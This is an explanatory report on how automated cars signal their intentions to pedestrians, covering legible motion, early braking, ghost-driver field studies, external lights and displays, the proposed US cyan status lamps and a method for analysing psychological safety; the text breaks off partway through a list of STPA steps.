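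Suppose a robot's hand is reaching for the right-hand one of two objects, which are 40 cm ahead and 10 cm to either side of the centre line. An observer expects efficient movement, and considers a path about half as likely for every 1.4 cm it adds to the shortest route to its goal. If the hand goes straight for the object, it is only 2.5 cm to the right after moving 10 cm forward, and the observer gives the correct object a probability of 69%. If the hand first swings out to 7.5 cm on the right, the probability at the same stage is 91%. But the swinging path is 1.4 cm longer, so an observer who knew the goal would consider it only half as likely as the straight one. The straight path is the most efficient and predictable, but it is less legible than the swinging path.

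Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), moderate exaggeration made the robot's intent significantly clearer to novices. Beyond a certain limit, they found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. The formula has no such limit because it assumes that observers keep believing the robot is efficient, but they stop believing this if the path is strange enough. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore restrict their planner to paths that are not too far from the expected one.

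### The braking example

A car approaching a crosswalk follows the same line whether it is going to stop or drive through, so only its speed can distinguish the two. If the car is designed only to minimize lost time, it will stop by holding full speed and braking at the last moment. Until then, it moves exactly like a car that isn't going to stop.

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs a deceleration of $v^2/2d$ to stop over a distance $d$. Over 40 m this is about 2.4 m/s², a gentle stop, and over 20 m it is about 4.8 m/s², which is firm but well within what brakes can do on a dry road. The table shows the car's speed at each distance from its stopping point.

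| Distance from stopping point | Brakes over 40 m | Brakes over 20 m | Does not yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 m | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 30 m | 43 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 20 m | 35 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 10 m | 25 km/h | 35 km/h | 50 km/h |

A pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s takes 2.9 seconds to cross a 3.5 m lane, and a car that keeps its speed covers 40 m in the same time. So once the car is 40 m away, the pedestrian can't safely start unless the car is going to yield. The car that brakes early begins to show that it will yield at that distance, while the car that brakes late gives no sign of it for another 1.4 seconds.

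A car that brakes late also misleads the pedestrian until it brakes. Suppose the pedestrian thinks the car is equally likely to yield or not, and that 70% of drivers who yield would have visibly slowed by the time they were 20 m away. If the car reaches that point at full speed, the pedestrian's estimate that it will yield should fall from 50% to 23%, even though the car is about to stop.

The robot hand's legible path was less predictable, but a yielding car can be both legible and predictable. Human drivers who yield tend to brake early, so people expect early braking and can readily recognize it as a sign of yielding. Early braking also suits passengers, since participants in Stange and colleagues' study wanted the car to brake even earlier.

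### What pedestrians read from a car's motion

Experiments with pedestrians broadly support the theory. The survey *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites studies in which people understood a car's intentions sooner if it braked early or its nose dipped strongly under braking. Harsh braking made pedestrians avoid the car. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) draws on studies showing that pedestrians often take a low approach speed as a sign of yielding, especially when the car is close to the crosswalk. They are also more likely to start crossing if the car stops farther back.

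Stopping farther back also gives people a physical reason to feel safer. If a car waiting 3 m from the pedestrian's path accelerates by mistake at 1.5 m/s², it reaches that path in 2 seconds, before the pedestrian has crossed the lane. From 10 m away it takes 3.7 seconds, and by then the pedestrian has left the lane.

In the crossing experiment *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants rated how important various cues were to their decisions. Yielding behaviour averaged 4.60, speed 4.48, distance 4.28 and time to arrival 3.80, all higher than any feature of the car's exterior. People may not know what influenced them, but the participants' behaviour fits their ratings. Whether they crossed in front of the car or behind it depended largely on whether it yielded, and the five exteriors made little difference.

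Less familiar movements communicate intent less well. *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) describes a study by Sripada and colleagues in which 1,104 people watched animated clips of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to show that it would stop. A shift towards the pedestrian made people think the car would stop for them, but the effect was small, and few participants seemed to understand the movement. Many thought the car was steering around them, that a human driver had made an error, or that the hardware was faulty. Under Dragan and Srinivasa's model, a sideways shift is evidence of stopping only if the observer thinks it is a sensible part of stopping. Observers don't have to learn this about braking, because a car can't stop without it.

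Human drivers creep forward, usually to show that they want to go first, but the movement is ambiguous. In a study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, also in de Winter and Dodou's review, pedestrians rated an automated car that drove past them in several styles. Creeping was prone to misinterpretation because people could attribute it to a human driver's mistake or to a program imitating human drivers. The study also casts doubt on whether automated cars should copy people in everything. Participants liked a car that kept near the centre of its lane, as they might expect of a machine, as much as or slightly more than one that replayed a human's driving.

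Most of these experiments measured understanding and crossing decisions, and the evidence that legible motion reduces fear is indirect. Dragan (2015) reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that predictable and legible motion increased people's trust and comfort when they worked on a physical task with a robot, but the experiment did not involve people stepping in front of a moving car.

### Ghost drivers

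Many researchers expected pedestrians to have trouble with driverless cars because they could no longer make eye contact with a driver. To test this before driverless cars were common, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues at Stanford University hid a driver in a costume that looked like a car seat (*Ghost Driver*, 2016). The driver saw out through thin black fabric and steered with the lower part of the wheel. The team added fake sensors and a "Stanford Autonomous Car" sticker to make the car look driverless.

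The team filmed 67 people who met the car on campus, 49 where a parking-lot exit crosses a pavement and 18 at a traffic circle that many cyclists use. Of the 30 they interviewed, 24 had noticed that nobody was driving and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided the car by walking around it. Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly started again as the pedestrian was about to cross. Both looked for a driver, apparently to find out what the car was doing. Others hesitated for the same reason, including one who had waited, begun to cross, and stopped when the car seemed to start.

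A late stop followed by a false start makes it very hard to tell that a vehicle is yielding, and it caused the only clear avoidance in the study. The comparison between days was informal, however, because the driver changed several things at once.

Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that pedestrians seek eye contact to press the driver into giving way and to check that the driver has seen them. Pressure is pointless with software, but people still like to know that the car has detected them. They managed without that confirmation, perhaps because they are used to crossing at night, when they can't see drivers either. Although they crossed normally, some interviewees said that they hadn't felt very comfortable or had kept an eye on the car.

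Later studies used the method in ordinary traffic and other countries. In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a car with a hidden driver stopped for pedestrians on real roads without using any special signals. Some were surprised and others didn't notice that the car seemed driverless, but all of them crossed in front of it. They did so "with little hesitation", according to a shorter account of the study, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019). By contrast, Li, Currano and colleagues filmed 130 people in the Netherlands for *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* and found that pedestrians did change their behaviour around such a car. Groups, for example, looked at it for longer than people walking alone did.

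*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. The researchers drove a Nissan Leaf with a hidden driver around the University of Nottingham campus in the UK and analysed the behaviour of 520 pedestrians at four crossing points. The car carried one of three experimental displays or none. Only four people crossed behind it, and over 80% kept their walking speed as they crossed. Several gestured to the car, apparently to thank the driver.

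Sixty-four people also answered a survey. In 81% of the answers about what had mattered most in deciding whether to cross, they named the car's speed, distance or position. In 71% of the answers about what else they would expect a future automated vehicle to communicate, they named something explicit, such as a gesture, lights or a sound. So people relied on motion and still wanted signals. They may want signals for the less obvious cases, or they may find it hard to imagine a car that communicates only through its motion.

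These studies show that most people will walk in front of a driverless car that is visibly stopping for them. They provide little evidence about harder cases, because the cars nearly always yielded. The Nottingham driver gave way to everyone, braked gently and kept to a 20 mph limit. Studying pedestrians who mistook a non-yielding car for a yielding one would have been a much better test, but a dangerous one. Two of the studies took place on university campuses, and two-thirds of the Nottingham respondents were 18 to 24. Rothenbücher and colleagues also suspect that people who enjoyed the encounter were more willing to give an interview.

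### Is movement enough?

Those who think movement is enough argue that pedestrians already rely on it when they cross. Sunglasses, glare and darkness often hide a driver's eyes, and observers of ordinary traffic rarely see drivers and pedestrians use gestures or other explicit signals. Motion is also hard to fake, and pedestrians need no training to understand it. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), an analysis of 620 publications, describes motion as pedestrians' primary source of information today and reports that researchers still disagree about whether anything more is necessary.

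Motion alone seems to be mostly enough to predict who will go first. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, trained a simple classifier on 275 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, filmed by drones at intersections without traffic lights. Using only distances, speeds and times to reach the point where the two paths crossed, the classifier was right about 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates how much a pedestrian can tell when deciding whether to cross, because each encounter was cut into many samples, and those near the end of an encounter are easy to classify.

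Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue that motion alone communicates too little, particularly when the car is slow. A car moving at 10 km/h can stop gently in 2 m, so it can get almost to the pedestrian before its motion has to show whether it will stop. In dense traffic, cars also slow because the car ahead has slowed, so a pedestrian can't take slowing as a sign of yielding.

A stationary car shows no intent through movement. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, a robot that hasn't moved is still at $S$, so the exponent $V_G(S) - V_G(Q)$ is zero and the observer is left with their prior belief, $P(G)$. How the car stopped may be informative, but only to someone who saw it. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Driving While Human* (2026) gives a driver's account of coming up behind a Waymo standing in a residential street, with no passenger getting in or out. The Waymo backed towards the driver twice,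 and the driver had to honk and reverse out of its way. This is one person's account, but neither that driver nor the startled passer-by could have predicted from a stationary car that it would reverse.

Eye contact seems to matter most in these same conditions. De Winter and Dodou describe an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues in which people held down a key whenever they felt it was safe to cross. Eye contact made people considerably more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting. It made no difference when the car was far away, and it didn't persuade people to cross in front of a car that was driving off. In a car park, which is also slow and unstructured, Uttley and colleagues found that pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. Ghost-driver studies at marked crossings could easily miss this effect, because pedestrians could already tell from the stopping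 car that it was safe to cross.

Pedestrians and cyclists also misread the motion of vehicles with human drivers. Habibovic and Davidsson examined 56 crashes at European intersections that involved pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. De Winter and Dodou take this as a reason to add explicit signals. Their argument is only partly convincing. The crashes show that people can see a vehicle and still misjudge what it will do, but a sample of crashes leaves out all the encounters in which people read the motion correctly.

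Movement is probably enough to show intent when a single car approaches a marked crossing at normal speed, if it brakes early. The case for an additional signal is strongest for cars that are crawling, queuing or standing still.

### The cost of yielding too clearly

Early braking may save time if the pedestrian responds to it, even though a car that brakes over 40 m takes 1.4 seconds longer to reach the stopping point than one that brakes over 20 m. Suppose the pedestrian steps out one second after the car starts braking and takes 2.9 seconds to clear the lane. When the lane clears, the early-braking car is still moving at 16 km/h, about 4 m short of its stopping point, and can drive on. The late-braking car has to stop completely and wait another second. This saving depends on the pedestrian trusting a car that is 27 m away and still doing 41 km/h. If the car stopped braking then, it would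 arrive before the pedestrian was clear.

Gentle early braking is also easier on the driver behind. The driver following one second back in the earlier example of a sudden stop must brake at 2.6 m/s² to avoid a collision if the automated car brakes over 40 m, and at 5.6 m/s² if it brakes over 20 m.

The drawbacks become serious when a car exaggerates its braking. Braking over 100 m would require a deceleration of less than 1 m/s² and show the car's intent very early, but it would take 4.3 seconds longer than driving normally and braking over the last 40 m. The drivers behind would see a car slowing for a pedestrian who was still far away, or whom they hadn't noticed. Some might overtake, and on a road with several lanes, they could reach the crosswalk just as the pedestrian stepped out from in front of the yielding car. A very early slowdown might also confuse the pedestrian, who could mistake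 it for a breakdown or a passenger drop-off, much as people lost confidence in the robot's most exaggerated movements.

A car that yields to anyone near the kerb will often yield to people who don't want to cross. Sun and colleagues warn of deadlocks in which the car and the pedestrian each wait for the other, and of frequent stops that slow traffic and waste fuel. Pedestrians can also learn to exploit a car that always gives way. Large and colleagues cite a ghost-driver study in Mexico in which some people played with the car to test its sensors.

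One remedy is for the car to show that it won't yield as clearly as it shows that it will. A car that isn't going to stop can hold a steady speed while it is still far away, and one with right of way at a junction can pull away promptly instead of edging forward. This only works if the car also brakes whenever somebody steps out, so pedestrians who know it will brake can still force it to stop.

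## Lights, displays and sounds for people outside

A car stopped at the kerb can't show intent through its motion, but a display on its roof could warn a cyclist that a door is about to open. Engineers call such equipment an external human-machine interface, or eHMI. It can be a strip of lights, a screen with words or symbols, a crosswalk projected onto the road, a loudspeaker or a pair of animated eyes. Google filed the first known patent for one in 2013, and by 2020 a survey had counted 70 designs. Researchers still disagree about what these signals should convey.

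### Status, detection, intent and advice

An external interface can convey four kinds of information.

| Kind | Example | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation status | A lamp that stays on while the car drives itself | What the car will do next |
| Detection | A symbol that appears when the sensors pick up a pedestrian | Whether the car will give way to that person |
| Intent | "Stopping" | Whether other vehicles will stop too |
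| Advice | "Walk" | Whether the advice suits everyone who can read it |

A signal that a car has detected someone comes closest to replacing eye contact. But the car may still drive on, just as a human driver who has seen someone may.

Tran and colleagues compared earlier reviews of the research and found broad agreement that a message should describe the vehicle's state and intent and should not tell pedestrians what to do. A technical report from ISO, the international standards body, also recommends communicating intent rather than giving commands such as "Go", according to Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2025) in *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization*.

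The main argument for displaying "Stopping" rather than "Walk" is that "Stopping" describes only what the vehicle plans to do, which its software knows. "Walk" also implies that the van in the next lane and the cyclist overtaking on the far side will not endanger the pedestrian, and the car may not have detected either. "Walk" is also meant for one person, but the display may be visible to a child at the kerb, a pedestrian on the opposite pavement who would have to cross another lane first, and a driver waiting to turn.

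If the advice is right for any one reader 95% of the time, and the readers face unrelated hazards, it is right for all of them 86% of the time when there are three ($0.95^3$) and 60% of the time when there are ten. People standing side by side face mostly the same hazards, so the real figures would be higher, but the chance of misleading somebody still grows with the number of readers. A message about what the vehicle is doing, such as "Stopping", avoids this problem because it is equally true for everyone who reads it.

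Pedestrians can use advice such as "Walk" more quickly than a description such as "Braking", because they don't have to work out what the advice means for them. In some of the studies that Tran and colleagues cover, pedestrians preferred direct instructions, but in others the type of message made no difference.

### What 620 publications agree on

Tran and colleagues compared research published between 2014 and 2025 with patents, vehicles on the road and regulations. They found agreement that pedestrians and automated vehicles need some way to communicate, which can be the car's motion, and that messages should be simple. Reviews also report that cars with external interfaces do better in experiments than cars without them, on both safety and efficiency.

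Critics question whether the signals are worth adding, arguing that pedestrians can already tell a lot from a vehicle's motion, that the designs are too varied for anyone to learn, and that signals compete for attention. Supporters answer that signals can convey more than whether a car will stop, such as whether it is driving itself.

No type of signal works in every situation. Bad weather and bright sunlight can hide lights, and traffic noise can drown out sounds. Text works only for people who can read the language. Light patterns don't depend on language, but people have to learn what they mean. Vibration signals work only if pedestrians carry a suitable device. Tran and colleagues think researchers should ask when signals help, and whom, rather than whether they are needed. They compare the debate to one in the mid-twentieth century, when major organisations representing blind Americans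 disagreed about whether anyone needed audible signals at pedestrian crossings. Those signals are now an accepted aid at complex intersections.

Of the 620 publications, 424 concern pedestrians, 73 drivers and 51 cyclists. Only 14 cover failures such as malfunctions and misleading signals, 13 cover how responses change with familiarity, and 10 cover places where automated vehicles already operate or undergo road tests. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how people react the first few times they see a working signal, but much less about how they react to a faulty signal or after many encounters.

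The results also seem to depend on how the signals are tested. Tran and colleagues cite a review by Rouchitsas and Alm, who noted that virtual-reality studies tend to give clear, positive results, while tests with physical prototypes or hidden drivers give more varied and sometimes inconclusive ones. Virtual reality may make the signals seem more effective than they are, since a simulated street has few distractions and a simulated car can't hurt anyone. But physical tests may also miss a real benefit, because they often rely on people's ratings, whereas laboratory studies can time each decision exactly. The four experiments described next used virtual reality or a questionnaire, so they are the kind of research that tends to favour signals.

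### Crossing in front of a car that has a display

Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, asked 153 people online how they would cross at an unsignalled crosswalk in front of an approaching driverless car. They first answered for a car with no external interface, then read about such an interface and answered again. The interface had a text display, an external speedometer, the silhouette of a pedestrian, an "automated vehicle" label and a loudspeaker.

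| What the person would do | Without the interface | With the interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross immediately | 0.7% | 8.5% |
| Cross when the car slows down | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Cross when sure the car has detected them | 21.6% | 28.1% |
| Wait until it stops, then cross in front | 41.2% | 30.1% |
| Wait until it stops, then cross behind | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| Not cross | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Another answer | 2.6% | 3.3% |

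When people compared the two cars directly, 80% said they felt safer with the interface and 15% said they felt less safe. The car's intent was easier to understand with the interface for 84%.

Marcus and colleagues report that the change in crossing decisions was statistically significant. Two-thirds of the test statistic comes from the rise in the number of people who would cross immediately, from 1 to 13. This was the riskiest choice, because it meant not waiting even for the car to slow down. The test also treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different people.

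The survey is better evidence of what people want than of what they would do. Every participant saw the interface second, just after reading an explanation of its purpose, so many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. No one had to judge the speed of a car. The display also gave pedestrians direct advice, which earlier researchers cited by Marcus and colleagues had recommended against. Some participants found it cluttered.

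A virtual-reality study tested a simpler signal and let people act. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, fitted a simulated automated car with a cyan light band on all four sides, which pulsed when the car was going to give way. Nobody explained the light to the 40 participants. Each of them played three roles, with and without the light:

- a pedestrian crossing a two-lane road
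- a driver turning left at a junction where, under German priority rules, every car had to wait for another
- a cyclist riding straight on while automated cars turned right across the cycle path

Some runs added bystanders, and others added a cyclist or pedestrians who crossed the participant's path.

| Average | Without the light | With the light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
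| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understanding of the car (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20, lower is easier) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

The light raised perceived safety by about one point on a seven-point scale. It helped people in all three roles, and the extra traffic did not significantly change its effect on perceived safety. This is more direct evidence about fear than most studies provide, because the researchers asked people right after each encounter how anxious or relaxed they felt.

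People's behaviour changed less consistently than their feelings. With the light, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner, cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer, and pedestrians' timing did not change. Cyclists also felt least safe overall. They may have slowed down to look at the light, since eye tracking showed that in two of the three traffic conditions they spent more of their time looking at the automated cars when the cars had lights.

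The automated car gave way whenever it met a participant, so trusting the light was never a mistake. The experiment could not show what would happen if people began to rely on the light without watching the car. All the participants were between 21 and 30, and three-quarters were students.

Colley, Jansen and colleagues used virtual reality to search for the best signal design. Each of 37 people crossed a road 20 times in front of a car that was stopping. After every crossing they rated the signal, and an algorithm used the ratings to choose the next version. It could change nine settings, including colour, size, position, flashing speed and the loudness of a voice that said "Stopping". The ratings suggested that the best design was a large cyan display flashing about three times a second, with a loud voice.

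Because the algorithm adjusted each signal to the taste of the person rating it, the high ratings are weak evidence for external signals in general, though Colley, Jansen and colleagues take them as support. The results are more useful as a starting point for designers, and they include sound, which many studies leave out. In Marcus and colleagues' survey, participants ranked the loudspeaker as the least necessary feature but repeatedly wrote that it was important for people with impaired vision.

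### Signals in two lanes

Most experiments use one automated car, so a pedestrian sees only one signal. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, put 45 people aged 20 to 28 at the edge of a virtual street with automated cars in the two lanes ahead of them. The cars moved at 14 km/h, four seconds apart. Some displayed what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), some displayed an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), and some had no sign. The cars in one lane could give way while those in the other drove on. A headset recorded where people looked.

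The table shows how long people waited before stepping out, on average.

| Sign in the near lane | Sign in the far lane | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 11.7 s |
| About the car | None | 8.9 s |
| Instruction | None | 7.6 s |
| None | About the car | 9.5 s |
| None | Instruction | 9.1 s |
| About the car | About the car | 15.0 s |
| About the car | Instruction | 14.2 s |
| Instruction | About the car | 13.4 s |
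| Instruction | Instruction | 13.6 s |

Signs in a single lane shortened the wait by two to four seconds. With signs in both lanes, people waited longer than with no signs and rated the task as more demanding. A study of one car would have found only the benefit, which could disappear on a street where every car has a sign.

The signs also drew people's eyes. When no car had a sign, participants spent 17% of their car-viewing time looking at the far lane. Signs in the far lane raised this to 34% if they described the car and 27% if they gave instructions. Ye and colleagues call this distraction, which is debatable because someone about to cross two lanes has good reason to check the second. Their evidence about errors is stronger.

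The errors occurred when the signals in one lane did not match the movement in the other. For example, a car in the far lane might stop and display "Walk" while cars in the near lane keep moving, so the sign is accurate for its own lane but not for the whole road. Ye and colleagues counted participants as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at the cars that were not yielding and also unusually little time waiting for them. Signs on yielding cars in the far lane caused most of these misjudgements. Instructions misled people more often than descriptions did.

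Participants nonetheless found the instructions more useful and more satisfying, and when only the near lane had signs, they crossed soonest if the signs gave instructions. But the instructions were also more misleading when the lanes conflicted, so preference ratings are a poor guide to which message is safer. This supports the reviews' case for stating intent.

The measure of misjudgement is indirect. Someone may wait only briefly because they have judged a gap well, so a low threshold for looking and waiting can't fully separate confident people from careless ones. Participants also moved a virtual character with a controller and couldn't be hurt. The cars were slow, so participants could learn little from their motion, and the signs probably had more influence than they would on a faster road.

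### When the light and the brakes disagree

A car's signal can also conflict with its own movement, for example when it shows "yielding" while the car is still travelling at full speed. Sun and colleagues cite work by Weber and colleagues suggesting that such mismatches confuse or distract pedestrians and make them feel less safe.

How far a pedestrian should believe the light depends on how often it is wrong. Take the pedestrian who thought at first that a car was equally likely to yield or not. When the car was 20 m away and had not slowed, the estimate fell to 23%. Now a light that means "yielding" comes on. Suppose it comes on for 95% of the cars that yield. If it also comes on by mistake for 1% of those that don't, the pedestrian's estimate should rise to 97%, but if the mistake rate is 10%, it should rise only to 74%. (This assumes that the light's mistakes have nothing to do with how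 the car is moving.)

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 m in 1.4 seconds, but a pedestrian needs 2.9 seconds to cross the lane. Even if the light is right 97% of the time, a pedestrian who steps out will be in front of a car that isn't going to stop about once in 30 times. Most pedestrians also don't know how often the light is wrong. A yielding light is therefore useful when the car also brakes early, but dangerous when it replaces braking.

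A light can still be useful when a car brakes well, because the software decides to stop before the car visibly slows, and the light could come on in that interval. But the signal would be wrong if the software then changed its plan, as it might if the pedestrian turned away.

Sun and colleagues propose showing the signal only when the pedestrian and the car seem to need it. Their system works out how hard one party would have to accelerate to reach the crossing point at the same moment as the other:

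$$a = \frac{2\,(d - vT)}{T^2}$$

The system calculates the acceleration a pedestrian would need to reach the crossing point at the same time as the car, using the distance to that point ($d$), walking speed ($v$) and the time until the car gets there ($T$). Someone standing still 2 m from the crossing point, with the car 3 seconds away, would need to accelerate at 0.44 m/s². A large positive value means the pedestrian is unlikely to get there first and will probably wait, while a negative value means the pedestrian is on course to go first. The system makes the same calculation for the car and compares the two. If the pedestrian intends to go and the car is set to yield, their plans already agree. If both are going to wait, a signal could break the deadlock.

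In a virtual-reality test, people crossed more efficiently with this selective signal than with one that always appeared at a fixed distance. They also looked at it less, and their crossings were no less safe. But as with spoken messages to passengers, people who come to expect the light may worry when it stays off, even if it is off because everything is clear.

### Signals on today's vehicles

Tran and colleagues found 29 concept designs for passenger cars, including an Audi laser that writes "Stop!" for pedestrians, Jaguar's virtual eyes and a smiling car from the Swedish engineering firm Semcon. Vehicles in service show much less. Tran and colleagues describe a funnel, with many ideas in research, fewer in deployment and fewer still in regulation.

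Waymo has one of the more elaborate systems, which includes a dome of LEDs on the roof of each car. In 2020 the dome displayed identifiers that helped riders find their car. By 2023 it could also show yellow and green symbols about people crossing or passengers getting in or out, and warn cyclists that a door was about to open. The cars can also communicate with emergency crews through outside speakers and play a high-pitched melody that helps riders with poor vision find their car. In 2025 Waymo added the reversing beeps that the law requires.

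The door warning is probably the best justified of these signals, because a cyclist passing a parked car has no other clue that a passenger is about to get out. The symbol about people crossing is for drivers waiting behind the Waymo, who may not be able to see the pedestrian in front of it and so may not know why it has stopped. If the symbol is visible from behind, it explains the stop to them, much as a message on the cabin screen does for the passenger.

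Other companies do less. Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. In China, Baidu's Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on motion, and WeRide uses a conventional horn, which suits local driving habits. Two smaller operators, Navya and Drive.ai, experimented with text, symbols and emoji. Tran and colleagues caution that they may have missed some signals because they reviewed only publications in English and sources on Chinese fleets are sparse.

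Mercedes-Benz took another approach with turquoise lamps, which it tested in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. Drivers of its Drive Pilot cars can hand over control under set conditions, and the lamps came on while the system was driving. Regulators have concentrated on this kind of signal, which shows whether a car is driving itself.

### The American proposal for cyan lamps

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had already planned to revise the federal lighting standard for vehicles without manual controls. On 23 October 2026 it announced a proposal to allow special lamps on automated vehicles (EconoTimes, *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps*, 2026). The proposal also covers trucks (Garner-Bunch, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, 2026).

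The most detailed account comes from Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. Under the draft:

- Carmakers may install the lamps but don't have to, and a driverless car without them would remain legal.
- The lamps must be cyan and must stay on steadily, without flashing.
- They come on only while the automated system is driving and nobody has to watch the road, and they go off as soon as a person has to watch it again.
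- A vehicle has four to eight lamps, with one or two at the front, one or two at the rear and one or two on each side. They sit at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground, apart from the other lights, and all switch on and off together.

Driver assistance that a person must supervise would therefore not qualify, however much of the steering it does.

The public has 30 days to comment after the notice appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. If it appeared within days of the announcement, the comment period ended in late November. NHTSA would then decide whether to make the rule final, so the lamps remain a proposal.

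Tran and colleagues found only one country, Singapore, with a law in force that can require automated vehicles to show their status with distinctive lighting. China published a draft national standard for such lamps in 2023 but had not adopted it by late 2025, and Potter wrote in October 2026 that it was still studying similar ideas. At the United Nations, where many countries agree on common vehicle rules, working groups on automated driving and vehicle lighting are discussing external signals. Existing UN lighting rules allow cars to project only white symbols onto the road. SAE, the US-based engineering association, has a voluntary recommended practice for marker lamps.

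The American draft could make it harder to signal intent. Researchers chose cyan for yielding lights largely because it had no other meaning in traffic. The draft would reserve cyan for automation status and bar carmakers from adding further cyan lights along the body. That appears to rule out the band that Colley, Kopp and colleagues tested, as well as the flashing cyan display that Colley, Jansen and colleagues' participants favoured. A company that wanted a yielding light would need another colour, but drivers already associate red with braking and amber with turning. However, reserving cyan would spare pedestrians from working out which of two meanings a cyan light has.

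### What knowing the status does to a pedestrian

A status lamp does not help a pedestrian tell whether a car will stop. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes an estimate only if it is more likely under one possibility than the other. The lamp is on when the automated car yields and equally on when it drives through, so

$$\frac{P(\text{lamp on} \mid \text{yields})}{P(\text{lamp on} \mid \text{does not yield})} = 1$$

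A pedestrian who knows that the car is automated and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will yield should still put the chance at 50% after seeing the lamp. By comparison, a car that will yield is much more likely to brake early than one that won't.

The lamp can still matter to someone who didn't know that the car was automated. Suppose a pedestrian believes that half of human drivers yield at a certain crossing and that 90% of automated cars do. Seeing the lamp raises their estimate of the chance that the car will yield from 50% to 90% before the car has done anything. If another pedestrian believes that only 30% of automated cars yield, the same lamp lowers their estimate. Both are relying on their beliefs about automated cars in general, because the lamp doesn't indicate this particular car's planned movement.

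Studies of behaviour near automated vehicles have produced conflicting results, perhaps because people differ in how much they trust the technology. Marcus and colleagues cite one study that found riskier crossing, because people assumed that automated cars would always yield, and another that found greater caution. A lamp might therefore calm people who already trust the technology and worry people who don't, and surveys show that more people are uneasy than comfortable with it.

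The "automated" label had only a small effect on the cyclists in Oskina and colleagues' study, which suggests that a lamp would not change fear much either, though a cyan lamp on an empty car could have a stronger effect than a sticker on a car with somebody at the wheel. People do seem to want the information, since participants in Marcus and colleagues' survey ranked the "automated vehicle" label third of six features, behind the text display and the car's movement. But the ranking doesn't show whether the label made anyone more or less afraid.

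A status lamp might also change how other drivers behave, because it would make automated cars easier to pick out. One simulator experiment found that people followed automated cars more closely, so the lamps might lead some drivers to do the same. Others might keep back because they expect the car to stop for no obvious reason.

The lamps make the least difference on a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat and rooftop sensors, which people can already recognise. They are more useful on a car like the Mercedes, where the person behind the wheel may be driving one moment and reading the next. Without a lamp, a driver in the next lane who sees that person looking at a phone would reasonably be alarmed. A pedestrian might make the opposite mistake and take a glance from that person as a sign that the car has noticed them. The lamp corrects both mistakes by showing that the person isn't driving,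 though the pedestrian still has to watch the car to find out whether it will stop.

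## Psychological safety as a design requirement

Early braking, cabin messages and external lights can each reduce some of the fear that automated vehicles cause, but in most places companies don't have to use any of them. By contrast, engineers follow a set routine to prevent crashes. They list what could go wrong, rate each problem, write requirements to prevent it and check that the finished vehicle meets them. Sirgabsou and colleagues want developers to analyse fear the same way.

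Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2024) presented the first version of the method in *Foundations for the psychological safety of human and autonomous vehicles interaction*. They defined the psychological safety of automated vehicles as the absence of unacceptable psychological risk. By analogy with physical risk, they defined psychological risk as the probability of psychological harm combined with its severity. Their 2026 revision merged the original ten components of psychological safety into four. They describe each component by listing what belongs to it, and the meanings in the table come from those lists.

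| Component | Meaning | What belongs to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Confidence that the vehicle will drive well | Perceived risk, the vehicle's appearance |
| Perceived control | The feeling of being able to influence what happens | Workload, ease of use, who is responsible |
| Predictability | The feeling of knowing what the vehicle will do | Familiarity, surprise, shock |
| Perceived support | The feeling that the vehicle will help when something goes wrong | Warnings, explanations, help after an accident |

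Predictability here is something a person feels, whereas in the theory of robot motion it is a property of the movement. The four components also overlap. Explanations, for example, appear under both perceived control and perceived support, and Sirgabsou and colleagues acknowledge that the components probably depend on one another.

### The method behind the method

Traditional safety analysis mostly looks for parts that might fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller gives commands, a machine carries them out, and feedback shows the controller the result. Accidents happen when the commands or the feedback fail to keep the system within safe limits.

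Leveson's way of applying the model is STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and write goals that guard against the hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback comes back.
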